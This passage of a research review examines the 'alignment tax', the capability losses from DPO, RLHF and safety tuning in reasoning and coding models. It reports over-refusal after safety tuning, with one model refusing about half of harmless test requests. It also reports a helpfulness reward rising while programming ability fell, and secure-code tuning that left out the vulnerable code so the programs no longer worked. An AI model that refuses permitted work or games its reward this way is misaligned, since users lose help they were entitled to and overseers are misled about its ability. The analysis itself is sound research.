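The rejected token's score falls, and every other score rises in proportion to that token's own probability. The favourite gains most, and the tokens behind it lose ground. With $\eta=1$ and four tokens, the result depends heavily on which token training rejects:

| Token | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
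| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Rejecting D frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains ten, nearly all from B and C. If B was the good answer, it has lost almost a third of its probability. Rejecting A instead spreads the freed probability over the other answers.

DPO also pushes the preferred token up, which this calculation leaves out. If B is preferred, D is rejected and both follow exactly the same text, the two $p$ terms cancel. Only the scores of B and D change, and B rises from 20% to about 41%. But two complete answers share the same preceding text only up to the first word where they differ. After that, the pushes act on different contexts and no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave open exactly how the pushes interact.

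Their experiments used 5,000 preference pairs and small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely, while the tokens the model already ranked first quickly became more likely. The average log-probability of these top-ranked tokens, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The researchers suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. As a remedy, they ran SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO, so that DPO would no longer push down text that was already unlikely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary version's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

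On-policy data should also help, because a model rarely assigns a very low probability to an answer it has just written. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why on-policy DPO often does better than DPO on stored answers. But on-policy data doesn't protect completely. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals, using its own answers to harmful requests, its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the "No" and "Never" problem recurred. The team prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers the model represented most differently. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but refusals rose less than with filtering.

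In the Llama experiment, though, the model became less safe, and neither team measured a loss in mathematics or translation. The same thing could conceivably happen with two solutions to an algebra problem that share every step but one. But Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the probability of answers may even help, by contributing to DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar material. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing as a fault to correct and traces it to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

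Yuan's results are what one would expect if DPO's downward push caused an alignment tax. The gap between chosen and rejected answers widened almost entirely because the rejected ones became less likely, and the model became much worse at choosing labels. Confirming the cause would require stopping the displacement, for instance by filtering the pairs, and checking whether the lost accuracy returned.

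### Fewer different answers

Kirk's team found that RLHF models write nearly the same summary of a post every time. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, looked for the same narrowing in answers to factual questions. Liu drew ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA and grouped together those that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. Liu then counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. The following shares are for 200 questions:

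| Model family | Base model | After SFT | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not available | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned as Zephyr | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned as Tulu 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Zephyr's last stage was DPO. Tulu 3 was also trained with DPO, but on different data, and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its outputs were almost as varied as its base model's, so preference tuning evidently doesn't always narrow a model's outputs. For Qwen, the comparison can't show which stage was responsible, because its developers haven't published a version from between SFT and the later stages.

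The measured narrowing also depends on the limit on answer length. When Liu raised that limit from 40 tokens to 200 on 50 of the questions, the Qwen share fell from 32% to 8%. Some of the fall is probably superficial, because longer answers can differ more in wording even when they make the same point. But the short limit clearly makes the narrowing look more common than it would be in ordinary use.

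Liu uses "alignment tax" for one effect of narrowing a model's range of answers. Some methods judge how sure a model is by checking whether its answers to the same question agree. If the model repeats the same wrong answer, these methods will wrongly treat that answer as reliable. Narrowing can therefore remove the disagreement that would have warned of an error, without making any single answer worse.

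The cost to a system that draws many answers shows up in pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, then over $n$ problems

$$
\text{pass@}k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big].
$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, is $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%. If tuning makes the model give one fixed answer to each problem, and that answer is right for 60% of them, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 60%. A benchmark that scores one attempt per problem would show an improvement, but a programmer who generates ten solutions and keeps whichever passes the tests would solve far fewer problems.

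Real changes are rarely so extreme, and narrowing can also be desirable. If tuning removes mostly wrong answers and raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% on every problem, pass@1 and pass@10 both rise.

Liu did not measure pass@k and counted the groups only on short factual questions, so the study can't show whether the missing answers would have solved anything. *SPS* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though for reinforcement learning. It describes squeezing, tracks pass@128 during training, and finds a limit on how far the model explores. A useful test for preference tuning would compare the same model's pass@k before and after tuning, with a large $k$. If pass@k did not fall, the lost variety must have been mainly rewordings and mistakes.

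### Safety and skill in overlapping directions

Young offers a geometric account. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. At some layer, let the unit vector $v$ be the direction that makes the model safer and the unit vector $c$ the direction that improves one skill, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. Tuning shifts the activations by a vector $\delta$ whose length is at most $B$, a budget that stands for the amount of drift the KL penalty allows. The gains in safety and capability are

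$$
\Delta_S=v\cdot\delta,\qquad \Delta_C=c\cdot\delta.
$$

To find the best possible trade-off, split the safety direction into a part along $c$ and a part along a unit vector $u$ at right angles to it: $v=\cos\alpha\,c+\sin\alpha\,u$. A shift that changes capability by $\Delta_C$ has used that much of its length along $c$. By Pythagoras, at most $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$ remains for $u$. Spending all of it there gives the frontier:

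$$
\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.
$$

Suppose that $v\cdot c=\cos\alpha=-0.5$, an angle of 120 degrees. Moving the full distance along $v$ gives the largest safety gain, $B$, but loses $0.5B$ of capability. Moving only along $u$ loses no capability and still gains $B\sin\alpha$, or about $0.87B$, of safety. A compromise that loses $0.25B$ of capability gains about $0.96B$ of safety. Most of the capability loss therefore comes from pursuing the last small part of the safety gain, which is why some training methods remove the part of each update that lies along capability directions.

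Young summarises the overlap in a tax rate,

$$
\tau=\lVert P_C v\rVert^2,
$$

where $P_C$ projects $v$ onto the space spanned by all the capability directions. With a single skill, $\tau$ is simply $(v\cdot c)^2=\cos^2\alpha$, and the largest cost-free gain is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. In the example, $\tau$ is 0.25.

Squaring the inner product discards its sign, which determines whether there is any tax. If the inner product were +0.5, $\tau$ would still be 0.25, but the largest safety step would raise capability by $0.5B$. Young describes an angle of zero, where $\tau=1$, as the case in which every safety gain must reduce capability. But at $\alpha=0$ the frontier equation becomes $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable loss occurs at 180 degrees, where $\Delta_S=-\Delta_C$ and $\tau$ is again 1. The paper allows for a "negative tax" elsewhere, but the missing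 sign also affects its main prediction. Young proposes measuring the directions before safety training and expecting the greatest losses in the skills with the highest tax rates. Without the sign, this method could predict the greatest loss for a skill that is about to improve.

The theory also predicts what happens as models grow. Some skills overlap with safety because of what they involve. Persuasive writing, for example, draws on much the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. Other overlaps are accidents of space, since a network represents more features than it has dimensions and can't keep them all at right angles. For two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the squared inner product averages $1/d$. If $m$ skills overlap with safety only by chance, then approximately

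$$
\tau\approx\tau_0+\frac{m}{d},
$$

where $\tau_0$ is the overlap that would remain in a model of any size. With 100 such skills, the accidental part is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.025 in one with 4,000. It does not shrink if the number of skills grows as fast as the number of dimensions. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to fall with size, and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to level off above zero.

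The theory depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the directions are straight lines that stay fixed during tuning, which is plausible only for small changes. It also uses one average shift in place of the different shifts that tuning causes on different prompts, and its size prediction assumes that unrelated features point in random directions. Young reports no experiments. The theory fits earlier findings, such as the losses that safety tuning causes in reasoning models, but Young does not count these as evidence, because other theories of a variable trade-off would fit them too. A fair test would measure the directions first, keep the signs, and check whether they predicted the order of the later gains and losses.

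The geometric account also differs from the drift account on how much the direction of drift matters, and an experiment could settle this. Young argues that the amount of drift limits how much capability a model can lose, while the direction determines how much of that loss occurs. The single curve that Shenfeld and colleagues found suggests that the amount of drift is nearly enough to predict the loss. Both could be true of ordinary training, which isn't constrained to avoid capability directions and may overlap with them to a similar degree each time. One could train two copies of a model on the same safety data until they reached the same KL divergence, removing the capability directions from the updates of only one. That copy should lose less capability if Young is right, but the same amount as the other if only the amount of drift matters.

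## Does safety tuning damage mathematics and long reasoning more?

Reasoning models are useful for studying the alignment tax because developers often need to tune them for safety a second time. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two models on 1,000 harmful questions: Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary assistant, and s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from it. The assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions and the reasoning model to 60.4%. Training on long solutions to hard problems had undone much of the earlier safety tuning.

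The team then tuned s1.1-32B for safety with SFT, using one of two sets of 1,000 harmful requests. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, every answer opens with the same chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then refuses. In the other set, a sample of a dataset called SafeChain, a long chain of thought discusses each request before the refusal. Training ran for five passes and could change every weight in the model. They tested each version on GPQA and on two sets of mathematics problems: AIME24, from a hard American school competition, and MATH500. The number of correct answers is in brackets:

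| Version | AIME24 (30 problems) | GPQA (198) | MATH500 (500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67% (5) | 40.40% (80) | 65.20% (326) | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% (12) | 58.59% (116) | 91.60% (458) | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33% (4) | 35.35% (70) | 48.80% (244) | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00% (9) | 51.52% (102) | 87.40% (437) | 56.31% | 30.8% |

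DirectRefusal made the model very safe but halved its average score. The model did worse on all three tests than the ordinary assistant it came from, so the tuning cancelled everything reasoning training had added. It gave 214 fewer correct answers on MATH500 alone, a drop too large to be due to chance.

The loss from SafeChain is less certain. The average gives the three tests equal weight, so three AIME24 problems account for almost half of the 7.1-point drop. Suppose the tuned model failed three problems that the original solved and matched it on all the others. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time in four. The drop of 21 questions on MATH500 is better evidence of a loss. In a simple two-sample test, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

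Huang and colleagues also tuned two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen assistant, and tested them only on GPQA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B went from 110 correct answers to 80 with DirectRefusal and 108 with SafeChain. LIMO-32B went from 98 to 69 with DirectRefusal and 82 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal again made both models much safer. SafeChain cut the DeepSeek model's harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%, and slightly raised LIMO's, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

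### Why SafeChain's creators reported no loss

The team that built SafeChain had come to a different conclusion. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tuned two smaller DeepSeek models on the full dataset and reported that it preserved their reasoning. As a comparison, they trained the same models on the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which contained no long chain of thought. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and StrongReject is a set of forbidden requests. All figures are percentages:

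| Model and training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Safe answers on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, untuned | 81.0 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 79.5 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| R1-7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 75.7 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 95.2 |
| R1-8B, untuned | 74.1 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 46.6 |
| R1-8B, SafeChain | 74.1 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| R1-8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 69.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 98.1 |

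The two teams' results differ less than their conclusions do. After training on SafeChain, R1-8B lost 3.4 points on MATH-500, nearly as much as the 4.2 points s1.1-32B lost. On AIME24, R1-7B fell from 12 correct answers to 10, while R1-8B rose from 5 to 13.

That gain of eight problems may come more from a poor baseline than from better reasoning. Jiang and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which tends to make these models repeat themselves. *SAVeR²* gives a MATH-500 score of 92.8% for the same untuned 7B model, nine points higher than theirs. If repetition lowered the untuned models' scores, any training that reduced it would raise those scores and could hide a real loss in reasoning.

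The training differed too. More than half of SafeChain's 40,000 examples answer harmless requests, whereas Huang and colleagues sampled only harmful ones. They also made five passes instead of two, at five times the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The amount of data can't explain their larger losses, because Jiang's models were trained on sixteen times as many examples, counting repeats. A larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so their style was probably familiar to the smaller DeepSeek models. Huang and colleagues suggested the same explanation for why their own DeepSeek model lost only two GPQA questions. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

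The GPT-3.5 comparison does show that the answers used for training matter. R1-8B lost 16.6 points on MATH-500 when trained on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 3.4 when trained on SafeChain's answers to the same requests. But GPT-3.5's answers both left out the long reasoning and came from a very different model, so either or both of these differences could explain the larger loss.

### Learning not to think

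Training on short refusals could teach a model to skip its reasoning in general. Skipping it is an effective way to make answers safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced the untuned R1-7B to start each answer with an empty chain of thought, its share of safe answers on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. SFT on short refusals also pushes a model towards skipping its reasoning, and a dataset of purely harmful requests has no examples that would train it to keep reasoning about algebra.

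Fine-tuning can also damage reasoning without any safety data. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-14B on chemistry answers whose chain of thought was empty or missing. The model got better at chemistry but quickly lost the ability to produce valid reasoning.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) tests the effect of missing reasoning separately from that of unfamiliar style. Each model wrote its own training answers, and the researchers then removed the reasoning from the refusals but left it in the answers to harmless requests. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests from 77.2% to 57.8%. Another model's style can't explain the drop, because Qwen3-4B wrote both versions. Short refusals also don't reliably make a model safer. Qwen3-4B gave more harmful answers when trained without the reasoning in refusals, whereas in Huang's experiment the shortest chains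 of thought produced the safest model.

### Learning from another model's answers

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the other explanation, that safety data a model didn't write shifts it away from its usual way of reasoning. They worked mainly with s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model. Before training, they had the model rewrite each example's chain of thought and answer in its own words. They kept the original text if a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions. They then ran SFT for five passes at the same learning rate as Huang and colleagues.

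Besides DirectRefusal, they used two datasets that contain reasoning about safety: STAR-1, which reasons from safety policies, and R1-ACT, which follows a fixed three-step pattern. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and the safety score averages three tests. All figures are percentages:

| Training data | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Reasoning average | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
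| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

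Rewriting helped with all three datasets and reduced safety little or not at all. Missing reasoning isn't the whole explanation, since R1-ACT's examples contain reasoning and the model's average still fell by more than half.

However, familiar wording probably accounts for only part of the 30-point gain on DirectRefusal. The original examples all share one six-word chain of thought, which rewriting replaced with varied ones, so the model may have benefited from seeing more reasoning as well as its own style. STAR-1 is a fairer test because its original examples already included reasoning of some length. Rewriting them raised the average by only 3.4 points.

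These results fit the drift account of Shenfeld and colleagues, since a model should need to change less to imitate its own wording than someone else's. Xie and colleagues looked for drift by comparing the tuned and untuned models' answers to MATH-500 problems. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the tuned model's answers became less similar to the untuned model's, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Measuring drift on the training prompts would give stronger evidence, because a model that gets more problems wrong will write different answers whatever the cause.

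Refusals may account for some of the drop in scores. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B refused about half of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, often using phrases copied from the training data. Xie and colleagues think the model also repeated such phrases in its mathematics answers, which would explain why those answers shared so few words with the original model's. If so, the model refused some problems it might have solved.

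The training was also heavier than safety required. Ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to raise the safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, though over-refusal was about as common as with a thousand. Training every weight seems to have been part of the problem too. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), researchers trained only a small addition to the weights on refusals, and reasoning stayed close to its original level. When Xie and colleagues combined a similar method with rewritten data, s1.1-7B scored 98.7% on safety, and its reasoning average rose from 57.8% before tuning to 59.2%.

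### Do small errors add up?

Long reasoning might also suffer simply because it is long. If a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, the whole solution is right with probability

$$
P(\text{correct})=q^n.
$$

Suppose safety tuning lowers $q$ from 0.999 to 0.998. On a 10-step problem, accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, which few benchmarks could detect. On a 500-step problem, it falls from 61% to 37%. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the loss, but it still predicts that accuracy should fall more on harder problems with longer solutions.

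Some results fit the idea that errors accumulate over long reasoning. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered s1.1-7B's score by 71 points on MATH500 and by 54 on the simpler GSM8K problems. Training on GPT-3.5's answers lowered R1-8B's scores on the same tests by 16.6 and 4.4 points. But when Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, its score fell from 94.1% to 58.1% on GSM8K and from 92.6% to 74.4% on MATH500, so the drop was about twice as large on the easier test. On AIME24, the hardest test, it went from eight correct answers to six. Accumulating errors can't explain why the easiest test had the largest drop. A model that had learned to refuse, or to skip its reasoning, could fail easy problems as readily as hard ones.

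Even these comparisons are shaky, because two teams got very different results from nearly the same training. Huang's team had already trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with nearly identical settings. Both teams' tuned models scored 35.4% on GPQA, but their MATH500 scores were 48.8% and 74.4%, a difference of 128 questions. Whether it came from the training run or the grading, that difference was larger than most of the effects discussed here.

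### Preference rewards and reasoning

These experiments all used SFT on safety data. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested whether preference tuning can also harm logic by training fresh copies of three 7B models with DPO at thirteen values of $\beta$. The logic score measured how much more probability a model gave the right answer than the wrong one on three questions (two syllogisms and an ordering problem). For LLaMA-2-7B, versions that separated preferred from rejected answers more strongly tended to have lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.27.

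That is a reason not to choose a DPO model by its preference score alone, but it isn't evidence of a tax, because the tables have no logic scores for the untuned models. The best of the thirteen versions might be better or worse than the original. The logic score also rests on only three questions, and Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at a setting where its logic score was slightly below zero, which suggests that the questions don't measure mathematical ability well. Pollanen interprets a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences, while researchers more often interpret it as a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference model.

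In a second experiment, Pollanen trained Mistral at $\beta=0.02$ and then at 0.01. Its logic score averaged −0.12 over five runs, compared with +0.29 for training only at 0.01. Pollanen concluded that training at 0.02 does lasting damage, but the two-stage models also trained for twice as many steps, which could have caused the lower score.

A commercial model gives a better view of what happens when preference and reasoning rewards are mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek published test scores for several stages of its flagship reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

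- R1-Zero came straight from the base model, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
- Dev1 was the base model after SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
- Dev2 added reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a small reward for keeping to one language.
- Dev3 went back to the base model for SFT on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning.
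- R1 added a last round of reinforcement learning, which combined rewards for correct reasoning with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety.

CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to estimate how well people would like the answers. All figures are percentages:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
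| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev3 is the right baseline for the effect of the last round. From Dev3 to R1, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and all three mathematics scores rose by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The round as a whole, which included preference and safety rewards, did not measurably lower mathematics performance.

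DeepSeek designed the round to protect reasoning. The model kept training on checkable problems, much as InstructGPT kept training on pretraining text. The helpfulness reward scored only the final answer, not the chain of thought. DeepSeek also used the preference and safety rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could go wrong. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. So the preference rewards may still have reduced the model's capability, with the reasoning rewards making up for the loss. To find out, DeepSeek would have needed to repeat the last round with the reasoning rewards alone.

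R1-Zero and Dev1 came from the same base model by different routes, and Dev1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the big drop from R1-Zero to Dev1 doesn't fit the definition of an alignment tax. But R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the olympiad and GPQA, so the route that made the output more readable may have reduced ability on the hardest problems.

### Mathematics compared with knowledge

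If safety tuning damages mathematics more than other abilities, a model's mathematics scores should fall further than its knowledge scores. Few studies measure both. *SAVeR²* does, for five existing safety-training methods, each applied to DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Across the fifteen tuned models, scores fell by an average of 1.9 points on MATH-500 and 3.0 on MMLU, which tests knowledge. MMLU fell further in nine models and MATH-500 in five, with one tie. AIME24 fell by an average of 4.4 points, which is only 1.3 problems. The method in *AdvChain* (2025) also left mathematics almost unchanged. A 7B DeepSeek model gained 0.6 points on MATH-500 and lost 2 on AIME24, while Qwen3-4B lost 0.8 and 1.9.

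Whether mathematics or knowledge lost more can depend on how the loss is measured. In *SAVeR²*, the 7B model trained with STAR-1, a method based on the dataset of that name, fell from 92.8% to 90.4% on MATH-500 and from 48.6% to 43.9% on MMLU, a test of knowledge. The MMLU drop was about twice as large in points. But the share of wrong answers grew by a third on MATH-500, from 7.2% to 9.6%, and by only 9% on MMLU. A model that starts near 100% has few uncertain answers to lose, so equal damage to two abilities needn't produce equal drops in score.

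The heavier training in Xie's study also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. Training s1.1-7B on STAR-1 data cut its score from 28.7% to 11.0%, close to chance on ten-option questions, while the model kept two thirds of its MATH500 score. With R1-ACT data, the MMLU-Pro score fell to 4.3%. A model that had only forgotten the facts could still get about 10% by guessing, so many replies must have contained no usable answer. The model may have refused, run past the 5,000-token limit or used the wrong format.

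The format of a task may therefore matter more than how much reasoning it needs. After DPO, Yuan's model lost most on a label-choosing task that involved no long reasoning, but whose answers were least like the wordy responses in the preference data. Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they usually write a chain of thought before answering knowledge questions too. If tuning shortens that chain, the MMLU score can fall even though the model still has the facts.

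## Does preference or safety tuning make models worse at coding?

Small errors matter more in code than in prose, since writing `<` instead of `<=` can make a whole program fail. Coding benchmarks therefore run the code that the model writes. HumanEval gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The benchmark then runs the function on several inputs and counts it as correct only if it passes every test.

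Many of the people who compare chatbot answers can't program, and those who can rarely run both versions of the code before choosing one. Preference tuning could therefore reward code that looks tidy and comes with a confident explanation, whether or not it works.

### Chat training for a model that already programs

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on ordinary conversation damages a programming model. They started with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters that had been further trained on Python code from GitHub, then applied their usual RLHF, whose conversations contained very little code. On HumanEval, the smaller models got worse and the larger ones got modestly better.

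Prompting alone could produce the improvement, without RLHF. The researchers put a long prompt in front of each problem they gave the original code model. The prompt described a helpful assistant and included a few sample conversations, some with working code. Before giving its code, the assistant in the prompt said that it had tested the code and knew it was correct. With this prompt, the original model scored slightly higher than the RLHF model.

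The large model could evidently already write the better code but didn't do so by default. GitHub contains both careful and careless programs, so a model trained on it needs some cue about which kind to produce. RLHF seems to have made careful code the default, which helps people who type a bare request. The RLHF model does better than the unprompted model but slightly worse than the prompted one, so whether there appears to be an alignment tax depends on the prompt. Giving both models the same coding examples would be a fairer comparison.

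Two further results fit this explanation. When the team put buggy code in the prompt, the RLHF models did no better than the original models, so RLHF had not made them less susceptible to bad examples. On answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, RLHF widened the gap in probability between popular and unpopular answers but made the models worse at predicting the text of both.

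### Training for correct code and for readable code

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, used preference pairs about code to tune five small models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. For correctness, they had a model write several solutions to each problem, ran them, and chose one that passed as the preferred answer and one that failed as the rejected one. For code quality, they built separate pairs on following instructions, explanation, efficiency, readability and style.

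Every model first went through SFT on the preferred answers. One copy then went through DPO, and another through BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers and also contrasts the best with the worst. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval in per cent and the average quality score out of 10, which GPT-3.5 assigned:

| Model | HumanEval before | DPO | BoNBoN | Quality before | DPO | BoNBoN |
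|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained* | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.2 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 46.3 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| *Instruction-tuned* | | | | | | |
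| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.0 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 72.0 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

The pretrained Llama gained almost 16 points with DPO, but still finished below the instruction-tuned Llama's starting score. Among the instruction-tuned models, only DeepSeek-Coder-7B improved on HumanEval, by two problems out of 164, and only with DPO. The instruction-tuned Llama solved eight fewer problems with DPO and eleven fewer with BoNBoN. Its scores also fell on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and on six of the seven parts of EvoEval, a harder benchmark, so the decline is probably real.

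The training answers may explain why training on correct code made a model's code less correct. The paper lists five datasets for the ten models, so the two versions of each model apparently trained on the same answers. If the pretrained version wrote them, SFT trained the version that was better at coding to imitate the weaker one. Llama's score had already dropped to 57.9% after SFT, before training with either preference method.

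The collapse that the researchers describe is much less certain. They call CodeLlama's 40% drop on HumanEval a catastrophic failure, but the pretrained model went from five correct answers to three. The same model solved 55.6% of MBPP problems before tuning and 60.8% after DPO. Because it could solve more than half of MBPP but only 3% of HumanEval, it probably has trouble with HumanEval's format. The instruction-tuned CodeLlama's quality score also fell by more than a third with BoNBoN, but only from 0.60 to 0.37 on a ten-point scale.

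Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that quality improves more reliably than correctness. Their results for pretrained models support this, since four gained at least a little quality, though from scores below 1.5. The results for instruction-tuned models offer little support, as only Llama clearly improved. The judge's scores were also rough, since its agreement with a human annotator to within one point on a sample of 200 problems was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

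There are still good reasons to expect readability to be easier to train than correctness. Names, comments and spacing run through a whole program, so almost every line of a preference pair shows good style. A working program and a broken one, however, may differ by a single character. Because DPO compares the probabilities of entire programs, it can widen the gap between those probabilities without learning which character caused the bug. Razin's team also found that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely when the two answers are very similar. Scoring differs too, since a judge can raise a readability score from 6 to 7 for one clearer comment, while a program that fails one test scores the same as one that fails them all.

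The published scores don't show whether training for quality alone broke working code. The correctness pairs also don't test whether human raters might prefer attractive but faulty code, because the researchers chose those pairs by running the programs. DeepSeek's failed run comes closer to showing that preference rewards can harm programming, because the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell.

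### Secure code that no longer works

A program can pass all its tests and still have security flaws. For example, a function that greets users by name on a web page may work for ordinary names but let an attacker run malicious code by entering it as a name. Developers can tune models to avoid such flaws, but for years researchers mostly measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another. A model could therefore score well on security by writing code that didn't work, since even an empty function has no vulnerabilities.

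Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked the same programs for both security and whether they worked. They tested four methods, two of which, SVEN and SafeCoder, change the model's weights. Before SVEN, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote 146 programs that worked but contained a detectable security flaw. After SVEN, its programs for 69 of those tasks were secure but no longer worked. The researchers read all 69 and found that the model had simply left out the vulnerable code in three quarters of them.

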